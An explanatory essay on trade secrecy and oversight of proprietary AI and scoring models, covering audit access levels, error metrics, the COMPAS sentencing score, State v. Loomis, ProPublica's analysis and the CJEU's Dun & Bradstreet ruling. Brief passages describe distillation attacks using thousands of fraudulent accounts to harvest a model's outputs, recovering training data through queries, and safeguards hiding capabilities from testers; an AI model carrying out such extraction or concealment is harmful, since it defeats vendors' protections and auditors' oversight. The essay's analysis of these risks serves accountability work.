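# Proprietary AI models and the duty to explain and monitor them

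## What vendors keep secret, and who has a duty to know

A proprietary AI model is one whose maker sells the use of it but keeps its inner workings secret. Banks, hospitals, insurers, employers and courts use such models to make decisions about people. For example, a lender might license a model to score loan applications. The vendor, the company that built the model, supplies a manual and a score for each applicant. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own work. When it rejects an applicant because the score is too low, the applicant asks the lender why, and the lender's supervisor asks it for evidence that low scores predict unpaid loans. The lender has to answer for the decision but cannot see how the model arrived at the score. It asks the vendor, which replies that the model is proprietary.

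People have objected to secret scores since lenders began to automate consumer credit in the 1970s. The current public debate dates from *The Black Box Society* (2015), in which the law professor Frank Pasquale wrote about search engines, finance and the scoring of reputations. Pasquale used "black box" to mean both a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, and a device whose workings nobody outside can see. He argued that companies were recording more and more about people while the law shielded the companies' own methods from view. Some reviewers doubted how much the metaphor explained. A search engine and a credit bureau may have little in common except that both are opaque, and they may be opaque for different reasons.

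### The crown jewels

Companies and their advisers often call the most valuable parts of a model its "crown jewels". *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, uses the phrase. *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, by the law firm Steptoe, gives a longer list for chatbots and similar systems: weights, training datasets and system prompts (the standing instructions a vendor puts ahead of each user's request). For models that score borrowers or defendants, the list also has to include source code, features and thresholds. Features are the facts about a person that the model takes in, and a threshold is the score at which the decision changes.

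A model's weights are the numbers that training sets. A rival who obtained them would have the finished product without having paid for the data and computing used to make it. Nobody can read a model's reasons from its weights, so they are of limited use to an overseer, but a skilled examiner with the hardware to run them can try experiments that the vendor's interface does not allow.

Source code matters most where people wrote the rules by hand. There the code is the product, and both a rival and an overseer can read it to see how an application turns into a score. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic whose weights come from training, and the program that runs it may be short and much like everyone else's. An overseer who obtained only this code would learn little about how the system produces its scores.

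A rival could use the training data to learn which sources were worth paying for and how the vendor cleaned them. The same data would let an overseer check which groups of people are scarce in the records and exactly what the model learned to predict. Features and thresholds are the result of long trial and error, but they fit on a few pages, so a rival could easily copy them. They also come closest to a reason that an applicant can use. A lender who knew that the model counts recent credit enquiries and that the cut-off is 620 could give a refused applicant a specific explanation.

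Vendors should not treat a model's error rates as secret. Error rates are little help to a rival who wants to build a competing model, and they are the first thing many overseers want. Vendors still withhold them, as the Oxford law professor Ignacio Cofone complains in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026).

### What makes information a trade secret

Proprietary information is a trade secret under U.S. federal law only if it meets two conditions in *Definitions* (2021), a section of the U.S. Code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value of its own because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, including formulas and program code. The measures need not have been perfect. According to the commentary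 on the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*, a prosecutor does not have to prove that the secret never got out.

Before 2016, the test for a trade secret was whether "the public" knew the information. Congress replaced those words with a person who can obtain economic value from it, so what matters now is mainly whether rivals know it, and hardly whether patients, borrowers or judges do. A regulator who receives a document in confidence does not count either. The definition itself gives an owner no right to refuse a court's demand for the information. It is part of a law against improper taking, by which Congress meant theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful.

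Trade secrets can cover many kinds of information. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, gives as examples cigarette ingredients, workplace diversity figures and the algorithms that inform sentencing in American courts, and regards the scope in AI as similarly open-ended. AI companies also rely on trade secrecy more than many others do because they have fewer alternatives. A patent holder publishes an invention and gets a monopoly in return, but patents are poorly suited to AI models, as the law professor Charlotte Tschider explains in *Beyond the “Black Box”* (2021). A company that has only a trade secret loses its protection if it publishes. Lawyers who spoke to Law360 for *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* also cited the lack of alternatives as a reason AI companies now sue competitors and former employees over secrets.

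### Why vendors refuse

The most obvious reason vendors keep secrets is money. In December 2025 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California over a law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The National Law Review reports that the complaint emphasizes how much xAI spends to find good data and the prospect of handing the result to competitors. This is sound as a general argument, because a company has less reason to spend heavily on something its rivals can then get for free.

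Vendors can also point to copying that has already happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three other AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic says the aim was distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* notes that whether distillation breaks trade-secret law is unsettled. Distillation resembles lawful reverse engineering in that it learns from a product's public behaviour, but opening accounts under false pretences looks like misrepresentation, which is unlawful. A vendor facing such copying has a practical reason to keep secret what its model's outputs don't already reveal.

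Security is another, less self-interested reason for secrecy. RAND judges that someone who steals the weights of a powerful model can abuse it almost without restraint. Another RAND report covers techniques and design know-how, which are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. An outside examiner who reads design papers and interviews engineers is therefore handling the material that a company finds hardest to protect. Even *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for outside audits of the leading AI companies, accepts that many details bearing on safety and security are legitimately confidential.

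Privacy is another reason to withhold training data. If a model learned to predict illness from patients' records, publishing its training set would publish those records. Withholding the dataset does not fully solve the problem, however. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that researchers have recovered training data from models through ordinary queries. This risk is at least a reason to be careful about who may query a model, how often, and with what extra signals.

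The last reason for secrecy is gaming. If applicants learn that a credit model marks down anyone whose card balance exceeds 30% of the limit, some will pay the balance off the day before they apply and run it up again the day after. Their scores rise, but they are no more likely to repay. This makes the model less accurate, and some of the harm falls on honest applicants. How much secrecy this argument and the trade-secret argument justify depends on exactly what someone has asked to see, which is the issue in the nH Predict case.

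### Secrecy and other kinds of opacity

Cofone distinguishes three things that can make a model obscure. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a vendor refuses to share information it has. Whoever keeps such a secret should have to justify it. The second is technical opacity, which remains even after full disclosure because nobody can fully explain how the model gets from its input to its output. The third is a lack of expertise. A statistician could follow the system, but the applicant, the applicant's lawyer and the judge are not statisticians, so they need someone to interpret it for them.

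Publishing the weights of a large neural network would end the secrecy but would not remove the other obstacles. A traditional scorecard has perhaps a dozen weights, such as points added for years in a job or subtracted for a missed payment, and anyone who sees them can see the reasoning. Llama 70B, a language model whose weights anyone can download, has about 70 billion. Reading them at one per second would take about 2,200 years and would not reveal the reasons for the model's output, because no single weight stands for income or honesty and the model's behavior depends on all of them acting together. Goyal and colleagues tried to detect lies in four models, including Llama. Even with every weight available, they had to train a second, smaller network to predict from the first one's internal signals whether a reply was true.

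Publication would help specialists who could run the model and experiment on it, but not an applicant without the hardware or training. Tschider adds the problem of "dynamic inscrutability", which arises because some models keep learning while in use, so even a correct explanation holds only until the next change. Tschider sees this as a reason to ask for outside tests and disclosure of how the company built and trained the system, instead of explanations of the algorithm. Cofone is much less patient with vendors but reaches a similar conclusion. Engineers who cannot say why a network gave a particular score can still say what data went in, how they tested it and how often it errs, so technical opacity is a poor excuse for withholding that information.

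### Who asks, and for what

The decision subject, the person whom the system scores, needs a reason specific enough to check against the facts and dispute. The Berkeley law professor Sonia Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), observes that a single mistake can ruin people, especially poorer people, by costing them a job, a home or a loan. Proprietary algorithms are hard to obtain through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, and Katyal finds that courts too often refuse defendants the source code of software that helped to convict them. For a neural network, though, a short, truthful list of the deciding factors would give such a person a reason they could check and dispute, which neither the code nor the weights would provide.

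A deployer needs a record of the model's performance. The record should cover validation, which tests whether the model is sound and accurate for its purpose, and performance monitoring, which repeatedly measures whether it still works on current cases. Monitoring is needed because of drift, in which the applicants or the vendor's model change and earlier test results no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues judge that, because AI systems are constantly revised, an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Employers who screen applicants with AI also have a legal interest in such a record. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over AI hiring tools, and argues that companies using these tools cannot judge their own legal exposure without some transparency. The writers are not neutral, since they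 had just filed a brief against xAI in the California case, but it is hard to see how they could be wrong on this point.

The public needs a description of what a system is for, what went into it and what tests it has passed. Most of the people who want one are voters, journalists, investors and insurers whom the model will never score. A description lets them decide whether to look harder, but it does not let them verify much, because too many of the details are confidential and understanding them takes expertise. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent auditors, who would need access to the private material, to examine it and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

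The first three of the nine cases below concern the person judged by a sentencing score, a credit score or an insurer's forecast of how long patients need care. The next two concern deployers, first banks and then hospitals. The sixth concerns the public and compares California's rules on training data with the European Union's. The last three concern auditors.

### Levels of access

Auditors describe their level of access to a model in terms borrowed from software testing, which Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define for AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs, as any customer might. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the raw score behind a yes or a no, or the probability a language model assigned to each word. With white-box access, the auditor can see the weights and the activations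 (the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an answer) and can retrain the model as an experiment. Casper and colleagues use a separate term, outside-the-box access, for access to source code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. Usage varies, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), for example, counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, so it is worth checking what an auditor who reports "white-box access" was given.

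Black-box testing produces evidence about the system in use and is easy to repeat. Someone who suspects a lender's model of discrimination can submit the same application a thousand times with only the applicant's sex changed, which nobody could do with a human loan officer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Google went further in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, and gave input-output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. A large model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers can miss rare failures, and an outside examiner cannot tell whether a good answer came from the model or from an added filter. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability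 Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that testing only the released product can miss capabilities hidden by its safeguards.

Deeper access lets an examiner learn more about a system, but it worries vendors because the same knowledge brings the examiner closer to being able to rebuild it. To reduce that risk, vendors could grant what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any procedure on a model but not copy its weights. How much access a given audit needs is an empirical question, and a later case reports an experiment on it.

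### Counting a model's mistakes

A lender can build a performance record from a model's scores and the loan outcomes, without access to the model's inner workings. For example, it could make 100 loans without looking at the scores, wait, and then compare the scores with the outcomes.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged as high risk | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Model did not flag | 4 | 72 | 76 |
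| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The model classified 88 of the 100 borrowers correctly, compared with 80 for a model that never flagged anyone. Its sensitivity, the share of defaulters it caught, was 16 of 20, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of good borrowers it wrongly flagged, was 8 of 80, or 10%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged borrowers who defaulted, was 16 of 24, or 67%. The false positive rate matters to a borrower who repaid but was flagged anyway, while a loan officer reviewing a flagged application cares about the positive predictive value.

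A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If it gives a group of borrowers a 30% risk of default, about 30 in every 100 of them should default. A well-calibrated model can still be of little use, for instance if it gives everyone in the table a risk of 20%.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well the model ranks borrowers by risk. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good borrower. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The table has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one defaulter and one good borrower. If we have only the flag, the model orders 16 × 72 = 1,152 pairs correctly and 4 × 8 = 32 wrongly, and the other 416 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore (1,152 + 208) / 1,600 = 0.85.

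Vendors like to quote AUROC because it summarizes a model in one figure that doesn't depend on a threshold. For the same reason, it can hide what a deployer will experience. If this model were used by a lender where only 5 borrowers in 100 default, with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, it would catch 4 defaulters and wrongly flag 9 or 10 good borrowers. Its positive predictive value would fall from 67% to about 30%, while its AUROC would still be 0.85. A figure from the vendor's customers therefore can't replace a count of correct and incorrect predictions among the deployer's own. The deployer can also count separately for men and women, or for two districts, to get an error profile, which shows who bears the mistakes.

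All these measures assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, and that assumption fails when the data are biased. Suppose the model had learned from loan officers' past decisions instead of from repayments, and the officers had turned down 30 of every 100 creditworthy applicants from one district and 10 of every 100 from another. Training rewards the model for agreeing with the officers, so it learns to treat the first district more harshly. The vendor then tests it on files held back from training, but those files contain the same officers' decisions, so a model that copied the officers perfectly would score 100%. The same thing happens when police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily and record more arrests there, and a model learns to predict arrests. Katyal counts such oversurveillance, and the absence of some groups from the records, among the main ways bias enters a model that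 looks objective. Casper and colleagues warn that test data can actively reinforce bias. This can happen without anyone intending it, and more testing on the same files won't reveal it. An overseer has to know which outcome was recorded, who recorded it and who is missing from the files, and often only the vendor can tell them.

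## COMPAS: a secret risk score in criminal sentencing

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a questionnaire and computer program that American courts, jails and parole boards use to estimate whether a person will commit another crime. Its vendor, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. More than a million people have been assessed since 1998, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* Each person gets separate scores from 1 to 10 for reoffending in general, violent reoffending and misconduct before trial. The vendor labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

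Officials fill in the questionnaire from the criminal file and an interview. It has 137 questions, according to *Machine Bias*, the investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica that made the score notorious. Some questions ask about the number of arrests. Others, quoted in *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, ask whether a parent ever went to jail and how many friends take illegal drugs. Part of the questionnaire is for a separate assessment of needs, such as housing or drug treatment.

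Northpointe has published the outline of its formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce the version for violent reoffending, which amounts to this:

score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × problems with work and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The w's are weights. Northpointe keeps them secret, along with its method for turning answers into scales such as "history of violence". An outsider can tell that an early first arrest raises the score, but not whether it counts for more than three past assaults. A sum of five terms is not hard to understand, so COMPAS is obscure almost entirely because of deliberate secrecy.

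### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high risk on all three scores. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The judge nonetheless cited the assessment when ruling out probation and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

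Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) sets out his three objections, all based on the constitutional right to due process, or fair procedure. First, a defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and Loomis could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret. Second, he had a right to a sentence fitted to him, not to a group he resembled. Third, the score took account of his sex.

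On accuracy, Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court found a denial of due process because a judge had based a death sentence partly on information the defence never saw. The Wisconsin justices thought his case was different because Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge, along with a list of 21 questions and answers that he could correct, such as how many times police had arrested him (12). That reasoning is fair for the answers and the scores, but Loomis was objecting to how the formula calculated one from the other, which he could not see.

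All seven justices agreed that a judge may consider a COMPAS score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may the score settle whether the person can safely live in the community under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge said it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. For future cases, the court required a written notice in every background report that contains a COMPAS score, with five warnings:

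- The vendor has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how it weighs the factors and determines the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
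- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process. Judges can do very little with the warnings, which the court hoped would help them decide how much weight to give a score. Suppose a judge reads that the scores may overstate the risk of minority defendants, and the defendant is a black man with an 8. The judge cannot tell from the warning whether to read the 8 as a 7, a 4 or an 8. A local validation study might have helped, but Wisconsin had none. David Thompson, an expert for the defence, had testified that judges did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge is therefore free to ignore the score or keep using it as before.

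The justices also knew little about how COMPAS worked. Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers to explain the tool and had got few answers. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the State said that it only compared each person with others of the same sex. The court approved the use of sex on the grounds that it improved accuracy, without determining which side was right. It had also refused, over Abrahamson's dissent, to accept a brief in which Northpointe offered to discuss the tool's history and accuracy. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

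### ProPublica's count

Two months before the Loomis ruling, ProPublica published a count of the score's mistakes in Broward County, Florida, which uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. Through a public-records request, reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom officials had scored before trial and matched them, by name and date of birth, to the county's criminal records. They counted as reoffenders the people with a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The error rates come from 7,214 people:

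| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (non-reoffenders scored medium or high) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (reoffenders scored low) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (people scored medium or high who reoffended) | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been scored medium or high risk. White defendants who reoffended were more likely than black ones to have been scored low risk. Some critics thought the cut-off was too low. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, the gap in false positives widened to three to one. The figures warrant some caution, because ProPublica's own spot check found wrong matches in nearly 4% of cases, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019)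 found an important mistake in the two-year data.

Northpointe replied that the score was fair because about six in ten flagged people reoffended, whether they were black or white. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended COMPAS as equally calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked both claims against ProPublica's data and found that they roughly held. The same claims about men and women would have failed. ProPublica found that 61% of the men rated high risk reoffended but only 48% of the women, and Broward County was not using the separate test that Northpointe offers for women.

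### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

Both sides' calculations were correct. In a simplified example, 50 of the 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 40 of the 100 in group B will. A score that either flags a person or doesn't is equally calibrated for both groups if, in each, 60% of flagged people and 20% of the others reoffend. Those rates are possible only if the score flags 75 people in group A and 50 in group B.

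| | Flagged | Not flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 75 (45 reoffend, 30 do not) | 25 (5 reoffend, 20 do not) | 30 of 50, or 60% | 5 of 50, or 10% |
| Group B | 50 (30 reoffend, 20 do not) | 50 (10 reoffend, 40 do not) | 20 of 60, or 33% | 10 of 40, or 25% |

A ten-point gap in reoffending rates has led to a 27-point gap in false positive rates. Suppose the vendor adjusts the score for group A until its error rates match group B's. The score would then flag about 38 of A's 50 reoffenders and 17 of its 50 other members, so 69% of flagged people in A would reoffend, compared with 60% in B. A judge would therefore need to know a person's group to interpret the flag.

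Chouldechova gives the general rule. If p is the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value, then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a risk score has the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ between them, unless it predicts perfectly and so produces no false positives in either group. The base rates were 51% and 39%, so no vendor of an imperfect score could have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe.

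This would also be true of a published formula, so disclosure could not have settled the dispute. The two sides disagree about which mistakes matter more, and the answer depends on how the score is used. If a high score leads to help, such as drug treatment, a group with many false positives may benefit from them. If it leads to a harsher penalty, as in sentencing, more people in that group are given one for crimes they would never have committed, and ProPublica's complaint carries more weight. Both standards also use arrests to measure who reoffended, so heavier policing of one group would distort both.

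### What outsiders learned without the formula

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) examined what COMPAS's secret formula added to predictions of reoffending. As *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes, Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. The participants predicted correctly 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid then built a simple statistical model that used only age and number of previous convictions. It was right 67% of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

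In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the vendor, equivant, suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their small model on the same records they built it from, which would make it look more accurate than it is. That is a minor worry here, since a model with two inputs has little room to memorise thousands of records. Equivant also complained that they had said the risk score uses 137 inputs when it uses six, the rest being questions about needs. The correction is fair, but the confusion came from the secrecy. Even "six" may depend on what counts as an input. Rudin and colleagues read the documentation as saying that the score for general reoffending combines two ages with three scales, which draw on 26 questions. Equivant also took the near-tie between the two models as confirmation that COMPAS works. It does confirm that, but it is also a reason not to buy COMPAS, since the small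 model is free and needs only two facts.

The comparison with lay people depends on how the test is run. Lin and colleagues got almost the same result as Dressel and Farid under the original conditions, in which participants were told after every guess whether it was right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback. When Lin and colleagues removed it and asked participants to predict violent rearrest, people were right only 60% of the time, against 89% for COMPAS. Only 11% of these defendants were rearrested for violence, so a rule that cleared everybody would also have been right 89% of the time, still far more often than the participants. The comparison with simple models held up better. A model that Lin and colleagues built did slightly better than COMPAS on general reoffending and equally well on violence. Their results favour statistical models over intuition, but give no reason to prefer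 a secret model to an open one.

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the COMPAS formula. They reasoned that people whose first arrest is the current one, and who have nothing on any scale that would raise their score, should have the lowest possible score for their age. If Northpointe's published outline of the model were right, those lowest scores would fall on a straight line when plotted against age, but they fell on a bent one. For general reoffending, each extra year of age lowered the raw score by 0.056 up to about age 33, but by only 0.021 after about 50. Northpointe's description of its model was therefore wrong, or at least misleading.

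The bend matters to the argument about race. ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, even after allowing for age, sex, past crimes and later reoffending. But it sorted ages into only three broad bands. The black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33, so this rough allowance for age could make an effect of youth look like an effect of race. Once Rudin and colleagues had subtracted their own estimate of the age effect, knowing a person's race hardly improved their predictions of the score. They also showed that a rule based only on age, which flags everyone 24 or under, produces a false positive rate about ten points higher for black defendants, roughly half the gap ProPublica found for COMPAS. Their reconstruction is only partial, because they had none of the answers on work, education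 or drug use, and only Northpointe could say whether their guesses were right.

Rudin and colleagues also found people with long records and very low scores. One person had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, but the lowest possible score for violence. They suspect typing errors or missing records but cannot rule out other causes. Errors are likely on a form this long. If clerks get 1% of answers wrong, about three in four forms will contain at least one mistake in the 137 answers. About one in four will contain a mistake in the 28 facts (26 answers and two ages) that seem to make up the general score.

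Glenn Rodríguez found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form only after a parole board had turned him down. Without the formula, he could not show that the error had changed his score, and the decision stood. His case shows a weakness in the Loomis ruling, because a list of questions and answers lets a defendant find an error but not prove that it affected the score.

### Replacing the secret model with a simple one

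Rudin and colleagues conclude that courts should stop using secret scores. Researchers have built models from age and counts of past crimes that predict reoffending as accurately as complicated ones, and some are short enough that a judge could memorise them and add up the score without a calculator. With such a model, Rodríguez could have recalculated his score using the correct answer. Rudin and colleagues concede that Northpointe put years of research into COMPAS and that companies need some protection for such work. But they argue that academics will build these models for free, so courts don't need the incentive that protection provides.

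For reoffending this seems right to me as a matter of evidence, though an open model can still be fed bad data.

In California, officials using a simple scoring system mistyped a man's criminal history. He was released and killed a bystander before his trial. Openness did not prevent the error, though it makes such errors much easier to trace.

A simple model can still be secret. COMPAS appears to add up a few terms, yet its vendor does not disclose them. A model that uses only two facts would be even easier to copy, so anyone hoping to sell one would have more reason to hide it. This conflict between selling a model and disclosing it goes away only if the buyer, here a court system or a corrections department, refuses models it cannot publish.

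The finding also depends on the kind of data. Age and past convictions are meaningful on their own, and a few facts like these account for most of what anyone can predict about reoffending. In an X-ray or a letter, no single pixel or word has a fixed meaning that a short formula could weigh. Developers use neural networks for such material, and evidence from criminal records does not show that a simple model could replace them.

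### Secret scores in 2025 and 2026

American judges and parole boards have relied increasingly on risk scores over the past decade, according to *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article on regulation. Some state laws require their use. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 survey of these laws included Kentucky, where judges must consider a risk assessment at sentencing, and Ohio, where the corrections department must choose a single validated tool. A validation requirement gives the state evidence of a tool's performance without giving defendants a right to see its formula.

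COMPAS is still in use too. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a University of New Mexico study, tests how well it works in a New Mexico jail, where the concern is misconduct in custody rather than sentencing. Jackson and Mendoza carried out the jail's previous validation in 2020, and the same two names appear on Northpointe's published reply to Rudin and colleagues.

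Cofone and Strandburg (2026) write in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that claims of trade secrecy and fears of gaming still routinely excuse secrecy. European law starts from the scored person's right to an explanation. Cofone and Strandburg instead propose disclosing the score's error profile, which a vendor can publish without helping competitors or people trying to game the score. Large differences in error rates between groups would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which whoever wanted to keep the secret would have to rebut. ProPublica's figures of 45% and 23% surely differ enough to create that presumption. So would the figures for almost any equally calibrated score where base rates differ as much as they did in Broward County, which is why Cofone and Strandburg treat such a gap as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of discrimination.

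## Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria: explaining a credit score without publishing the formula

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her too great a risk. The check came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments. The customer, called CK in the court papers, asked how the company had arrived at its score. The company replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and the information it sent her showed very good credit standing.

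Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the score. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to say more, and lost in October 2019. That ruling became final, but the company still told CK nothing new, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued the city, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to help determine exactly what the company had to tell her. The expert's minimum list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers so that CK could check this information, but a competitor who obtained everything on the list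 would have had the model.

The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose rulings on EU law bind national courts. The CJEU answered in 2025 with its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

### What counts as an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. A company may make them if a contract requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human review, give their side and contest the result. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

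In December 2023, in a case about Germany's dominant credit bureau, SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. The court rejected the argument, long used by credit agencies, that they only supplied a number and the bank or phone operator made the decision. Without that ruling, an applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the deployer did not know the logic and the vendor had not made the decision.

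Legal scholars had disputed for years whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, because the word appears only in a recital, part of the non-binding introduction. In CK's case the CJEU held that it does. The GDPR requires "meaningful" information, a term closer to "useful" in the Dutch text, "relevant" in the Romanian and "significant" in the Spanish, and the judges decided that the information had to be all of these. They also reasoned that a person who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it. CK was therefore entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

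Neither a formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets that standard, because most people could not follow either. A model's complexity does not excuse its owner from explaining it. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. CK might have learned, for instance, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

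The CJEU held that handing over a formula is not enough, and it cited official guidance under which companies need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. It did not hold that a formula may always stay secret, or say which items on the expert's list CK should get. It did say that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the favorable result it had sent CK and the one that lost her the contract.

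### Who examines a claimed secret

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR because the competing interests must be weighed case by case, and a country cannot fix the outcome in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Protecting trade secrets must not leave the person with no information at all.

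The judges in *Loomis* had accepted Northpointe's secrecy without seeing how COMPAS weighed its factors. Under the CJEU's procedure, somebody outside the company examines the formula. This poses little risk to the vendor, since officials at data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave. But the applicant has to trust that the official has time to examine the model and understands it well enough to notice a misleading explanation. The CJEU also gave little guidance on how to weigh the vendor's trade secrets against the applicant's right to an explanation, so two authorities could reach opposite results on the same formula.

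### How national courts and authorities have applied the ruling

Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for credit agencies. It expected explanations to meet a high standard and address the individual case. Agencies that claimed a trade secret would have to submit it for review, and those that failed to explain or cooperate risked fines. In Germany, the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth, 2025) went further, requiring an explanation of which data affect a score, how, and with what weight. It held that trade secrecy was no defence.

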